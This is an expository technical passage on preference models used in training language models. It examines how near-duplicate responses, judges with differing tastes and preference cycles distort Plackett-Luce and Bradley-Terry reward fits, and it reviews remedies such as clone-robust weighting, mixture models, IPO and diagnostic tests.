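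The size of a reward matters most when a rare success is worth a lot. If one strategy earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and another always earns 5, the first has twice the average reward but loses 90% of comparisons, so a rule based on pairwise order would favour the second. Discarding sizes may also slow learning. On a simulated running robot, Follow the Winners learned more slowly at first than a standard method that uses reward sizes, though one version reached a comparable score after a billion steps. The standard method also had a second network to predict rewards, which may account for some of its early lead.

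Sokoban and Search-R1 cannot settle the question for language models because rewards of 0 and 1 contain little information beyond their order. The programming experiments of Yamashita and colleagues come closer because the reward was the fraction of tests passed. Their ranking loss used only the order of those fractions, while GRPO used the fractions themselves, and the two methods scored within a point of each other on MBPP with both the smaller and the larger model.

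## Near-duplicate responses and judges who disagree

The Plackett-Luce model makes two strong assumptions about judges. The first, the choice axiom, is that the odds of a judge choosing one response over another don't depend on what other responses are available. This is implausible when some of the responses are near-copies. The second is that each response has a single reward and judges differ only by random noise, which is implausible when groups of people want different things.

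### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, and the commuter doesn't care about colour, so each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3. The predicted chance of driving therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas a sensible prediction would keep it at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960, using musical recordings instead of buses.

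Responses sampled from one policy are often near-copies. Suppose A has worth 4 and B has worth 2, so A beats B two times in three. If the judge sees A and three wordings of B, the model gives A a probability of $4/(4+2+2+2) = 0.4$ of being chosen. But a judge who treats the three wordings as one answer still picks A two times in three, and each wording of B one time in nine. Fitting the model to these choices gives A odds of six to one over each wording, so the estimated reward gap is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ instead of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

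The error is worse when the better response is the one with copies. With three wordings of A and one of B, the judge picks each wording of A with probability 2/9 and B with probability 1/3. The fit then ranks B above every wording of A, although the judge picks some wording of A two times in three.

Comparing A with one copy of B at a time avoids the problem. A wins two thirds of these comparisons and the copies tie with each other, so a worth of 4 for A and 2 for each of the three copies fits every pair. Fitting the model to whole rankings is less reliable. The table gives the fitted odds of A over B, which should be 2, for a judge who lists the copies next to each other in random order.

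| Data and loss | Three copies of B | Three copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice only | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Full ranking, all pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With three copies of B, the Plackett-Luce likelihood counts ranking A last as three lost choices but ranking A first as only one win, so it underestimates A.

### A reward model that learned the wrong order

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced the reversal in a real reward model. They used GPT-3.5 to write short answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 to write fuller ones. GPT-4 also judged the answers, with instructions that favoured fuller answers 70% of the time and short ones 30%. After training on pairs, the reward model almost always scored the fuller answer higher. After training on sets of one short answer and three fuller ones, it tended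 to score the short answer higher, and it predicted fewer than half of the test choices correctly.

The arithmetic is the same as before. The short answer won about 30% of the time, and the three fuller answers split the other 70%, about 23% each. The published experiment used one prompt and a simulated judge, but Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts.

A policy that already favours the kind of answer most judges prefer makes the reversal more likely, because it samples more copies of that kind. Xu and colleagues analyse two kinds of answer, with judges who have no preference between answers of the same kind. The fitted model ranks the majority's favourite second if its share of the votes is smaller than its average share of the responses in mixed sets, meaning sets that contain both kinds. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind and the policy produces it 80% of the time.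 In mixed sets of four, that kind makes up 66% of the responses on average, so the fitted model favours the other kind. In mixed pairs its share is always half, so the model ranks the majority's favourite first.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a larger set into several pairs, but did not test it. The conversion works for complete rankings, as the table shows, but not when the judge names only the best response. With three copies of B, A beats a given copy in six sets out of nine and loses to it in one, so the odds are again six to one. A developer who has only best-response choices has to remove near-copies before showing the set to the judge, or count them as one option in the likelihood.

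Training on pairs also doesn't protect a method that uses the policy's own log-probability as the score, without a reference policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has ten possible wordings to one that has a hundred. With enough data, such a method makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the policy expresses the preferred idea only 13% of the time. DPO avoids this particular error because its scores are relative to a reference policy, which already divides its probability among the wordings.

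### Near-copies in a dataset of pairs

When judges have different tastes, near-copies can change even a reward fitted to pairs. Suppose 70% of judges rank three poems DEF, from best to worst, and 30% rank them EFD. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to such a mixture orders the responses by their Borda count, a voting-theory score equivalent to the average win rate against the alternatives. D wins 70% of the time against each of the others. E wins 30% against D and 100% against F, for an average of 65%, so D ranks above E.

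Adding a copy of F, which nobody ranks first, raises E's average to 77% and leaves D's at 70%. E therefore overtakes D, although 70% of judges prefer D to everything else. If all judges followed one Bradley-Terry model, the extra copy would not change their order.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose weighting the responses. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each pair of responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights. A near-copy therefore shares the original's weight instead of adding to it. They prove that adding a sufficiently close copy changes the fitted rewards very little if judges give similar rewards to nearby responses and the data represent every pair accurately.

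To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the averages under the weighted fit. They built this case to show the problem, and say it doesn't establish how common the problem is. The weighted fit also depends on a measure of distance that matches what judges regard as the same answer.

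### Two groups behind one reward

Suppose instead that half the judges give D, E and F worths of 100, 10 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 10 and 100. The two groups' preferences cancel, so the votes on every pair split evenly. A fit to pairs gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts that each comes first a third of the time. The table compares this prediction with the actual first choices and with two other fits of a single reward.

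| | D first | E first | F first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shares | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| Fit to all pairs | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fit to full rankings, Plackett-Luce | 0.303 | 0.395 | 0.303 |
| Fit to top choices | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.455 |

The full likelihood gives E the highest reward because most judges who rank D or F first put E second, even though fewer than one judge in ten ranks E first. The fit to top choices gets the first row right but predicts that D beats E 83% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The error Nagpal predicted for polarizing subjects is large in this example.

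The rankings contain evidence of the two groups. Overall, E beats F half the time, but among judges who put D first, E beats F 90% of the time. A single Plackett-Luce model cannot reproduce this difference, because under the model the odds of E beating F are the same whether or not D is ranked first.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the judges' average reward from pairs, even with two judges and two responses. If D beats E in 55% of votes, both judges may have a reward gap of 0.2, or one may have a gap of 10 and the other a gap of −2.2. The average gap is 0.2 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that DPO on anonymous pairs cannot in general find the policy with the highest average reward, and that DPO's policy follows the Borda count instead.

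### Telling groups from noise

A 50:50 split could come from groups of judges with opposite preferences, from judges who answer almost at random, or from judges with no preference who had to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these cases.

Asking the same judge twice helps. Let $m$ be a judge's probability of choosing D minus the probability of choosing F. Then

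$$P(\text{two judges disagree}) - P(\text{one judge gives two different answers}) = \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(m)$$

where the variance is taken across judges. In the example with two groups, two randomly chosen judges disagree about D and F half the time, but a judge asked twice changes the answer only 2% of the time. The gap of 48 percentage points comes from lasting differences between judges. Adding a "no preference" button identifies the judges who don't care. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the judge's opinion, so judges who remember their first answer will make the groups look more sharply divided than they are.

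Longer rankings are another source of evidence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues that also finds pairwise comparisons insufficient when hidden groups have different preferences, and argues for richer feedback.

### Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models

A mixture gives each group its own Plackett-Luce model. If group $c$ makes up a share $\alpha_c$ of the judges and gives the ranking $\sigma$ probability $P_c(\sigma)$, the whole population gives it probability

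$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\sigma)$$

where $k$ is now the number of groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit such mixtures to language models, with a DPO score for each group. They use expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning rankings to groups and refitting the groups. The first step computes the probability that ranking $i$ came from group $c$:

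$$\gamma_{i,c} = \frac{\alpha_c\, P_c(\sigma_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \alpha_l\, P_l(\sigma_i)}$$

With the two groups above, the ranking DEF has a 99.9% probability of coming from the first group, and DFE has a 91% probability. The second step sets each $\alpha_c$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,c}$ over the rankings, then trains each group's model on all the rankings, weighting ranking $i$ by $\gamma_{i,c}$.

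Short rankings may not be enough to identify the groups of judges. Suppose half the judges rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. If each judge ranks only three of the four, the data look the same as if half the judges preferred the order ABDC and half preferred BACD. More generally, Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 proof that rankings of $m$ responses cannot always identify $k$ groups when $m \le 2k-1$. Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses.

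MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them, unordered, below those the judge ranked. Li and colleagues prove that partial rankings of the larger set can identify the groups if the extra responses have distinct scores. But the proof applies to rankings in which judges could have put any response first, and no judge has seen the extra ones. Placing them all at the bottom assumes they are worse than the ranked responses and adds no evidence about which group a judge belongs to.

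The longer lists would be expensive to train on, so MoPLEx runs the model on only a few responses and estimates the other scores. If $h(y)$ is the numerical representation of a response's tokens at the model's input and $y_0$ is a response with a known score, the estimate is

$$r(y) \approx r(y_0) + \nabla_h r(y_0) \cdot \big(h(y) - h(y_0)\big)$$

averaged over the responses with known scores. Li and colleagues describe the error as below 5%, but their measure is the squared relative error, and 5% on that scale is a typical error of about 22%. The approximation still cut memory use by up to two thirds, and using exact scores instead raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

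They tested the method with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. UltraFeedback ranks four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and each criterion served as a group. Persona contains pairs judged from the viewpoints of 12 demographic profiles. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly.

| Method | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | 58.2 | 57.7 |
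| LiPO, one model | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Best of three Bradley-Terry mixtures | 60.6 | 53.2 |
| MoPLEx | 75.0 | 76.4 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from separating the groups. Leaving out the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%. Splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it to 71.6%, but the standard deviations over three runs were almost 3 points, so it is uncertain whether Plackett-Luce is better than pairs within a mixture.

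MoPLEx also assigned 57% of the Persona comparisons to the right profile. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if the texts contained no clue to the profile, even a perfect method could identify one of 12 equally common profiles at most one time in six. Most of that success must therefore come from the prompts and responses, and it might not carry over to data where every group judges the same texts. Recording which judge made each ranking would be a more direct way to find groups, since a developer could then combine each judge's rankings.

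### Letting the user choose

A mixture produces several policies, and the developer still has to decide which one should answer a new user. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose showing each user several responses from one policy and letting the user pick. They prove that for any number of responses $k$, some policy's $k$ samples contain the user's choice with probability at least

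$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

when the user also sees one response from any rival policy. The result holds for mixtures of Plackett-Luce models and for populations in which each person has a fixed ranking.

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom submits one response and tries to have it chosen. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and no player can do better by switching policies. If one player does switch, the other $k$ responses therefore still win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

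With the two opposed groups and $k = 2$, the policy that gives D half the time and F the other half achieves this. Its two samples win 2/3 of the time against either D or F, and 73% of the time against E. Showing the compromise E twice wins only 56% of the time against D.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, which is the case $k=1$. If a majority prefers one response to every alternative, the policy always gives that response, so extra samples are useless. Cai and Zheng prove that the policy's guarantee can stay arbitrarily close to 50% however many samples the user sees.

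Their own guarantee improves slowly, since it takes nine responses to reach 90% and 99 to reach 99%. No method can guarantee more in general. When users choose according to Plackett-Luce, the calculation also has the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Two identical copies of E beat a third copy two times in three, because the model treats each copy as another chance to be chosen, even though a real user gains nothing from the repetition.

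### Preferences that go in circles

A population can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three equal groups rank poems D, E and F in the orders DEF, EFD and FDE. Two thirds of people prefer D to E, two thirds prefer E to F, and two thirds prefer F to D. A single Plackett-Luce model fitted to these rankings gives all three poems the same reward and predicts a tie for every pair. A mixture of three models can reproduce the cycle.

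Nash learning would produce each poem a third of the time here, a mix that voting theorists call a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares such lotteries with standard RLHF in a simulation. With two options, the RLHF policy almost always gave the majority's favourite. Adding a third option made it switch almost entirely to the other original option, while the maximal lottery stayed with the favourite.

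In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to replacing pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, even when the preferences contain no cycles. The reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, so raising a win rate from 50% to 60% widens the gap by 0.41, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% widens it by 2.31. If everyone prefers A to B, the gap is infinite and the best policy never gives B, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

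Small samples of judges often agree unanimously even when the population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen judges all pick A 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is more vulnerable to this problem than training with a separate reward model, because developers regularise reward models, which keeps the reward gaps between responses finite in practice.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of being preferred, rather than its log-odds, minus the usual penalty. When A always beats B and the data contain only this pair, IPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. This factor is 1.65 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. But IPO scores each response by its average win rate against the responses in the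 data, so a second copy of F would still lift E above D in the earlier example.

### Testing the model on rankings

The choice axiom makes predictions that rankings can contradict. Mollica and Tardella (2022), in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling*, take all the judges who still have both $i$ and $j$ available at stage $t$ of a ranking. Under Plackett-Luce, a fraction $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$ of them should place $i$ above $j$, whatever the stage. If $O_{ijt}$ is the number who do and $E_{ijt}$ the number the fitted model expects, the test statistic is

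$$X^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \sum_{i<j} \frac{(O_{ijt} - E_{ijt})^2}{E_{ijt}}$$

To decide whether the observed value is too large, researchers simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted model and count how many give a value at least as high. Among 100 judges from the two opposed groups, about 45 would put D first, and 41 of those would put E above F. Under a model with equal rewards, the expected number is only 23.

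In simulations with 300 to 600 rankings, the test that most often detected a wrong model compared the number of times each item landed in each place with the number the model predicted. When rankings were long and numerous, the choice-axiom test did about as well at detecting some kinds of wrong model, but much worse at detecting others. With 40 items, most of the tests rejected correct models too often.

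Mollica and Tardella then examined 143 graduates' rankings of ten occupations by prestige. Their model extends Plackett-Luce by also estimating the order in which judges assign the ranks. The choice-axiom test rejected the single-group model ($p = 0.025$), while a test on first choices alone did not ($p = 0.164$). A mixture of two groups fitted better, and both groups passed the choice-axiom test, although two other tests still showed some misfit in the larger group.

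The two groups seem to agree about prestige, since both put faculty members near the top and foremen near the bottom. In the model, the larger group fills the ranking from the bottom up and the smaller group fills it from the top down. Groups in a mixture can thus reflect how people carry out the task as well as what they prefer.

These tests need many rankings of the same items, which a developer could collect for a few prompts. The developer could test the problem with near-copies more directly by showing one group of judges A and B, showing another group A, B and a rewording of B, and comparing how often each group picks A.

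### When a wrong model still gets the order right

A model can misstate probabilities and still put responses in a useful order. Procaccia and colleagues show why for Bradley-Terry fits. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a small penalty that keeps rewards from growing without limit. If the data give every pair equal weight, the fitted rewards satisfy

$$\text{actual win rate}(y) = \lambda\, r(y) + \text{predicted win rate}(y)$$

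where both rates are averages over all the responses in the data. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher actual win rate always gets the higher reward, whether or not the judges follow the model.

This is a good defence when judges agree on the order and differ only by noise. A better response then wins more often against every opponent, so the fitted order is correct even if the noise isn't Gumbel. The defence is weaker when judges have different tastes. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative has an average win rate above one half, so it cannot come last. It may still lose first place to a compromise, as D did. If some pairs appear much more often than others, the theorem no longer applies.

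The defence also doesn't apply to the Plackett-Luce likelihood of full rankings. With the two opposed groups, every response had the same average win rate, but fitting that likelihood ranked E first.

A developer who samples several responses and returns the one with the highest reward only needs the rewards to be in the correct order. Training a policy also requires accurate reward gaps, because their size determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In the first example, the near-copies of B increased a gap from $\log 2$ to $\log 6$ without changing the order. At $\beta = 1$ that error triples the policy's odds of giving A rather than any particular copy of B, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by 59,049.
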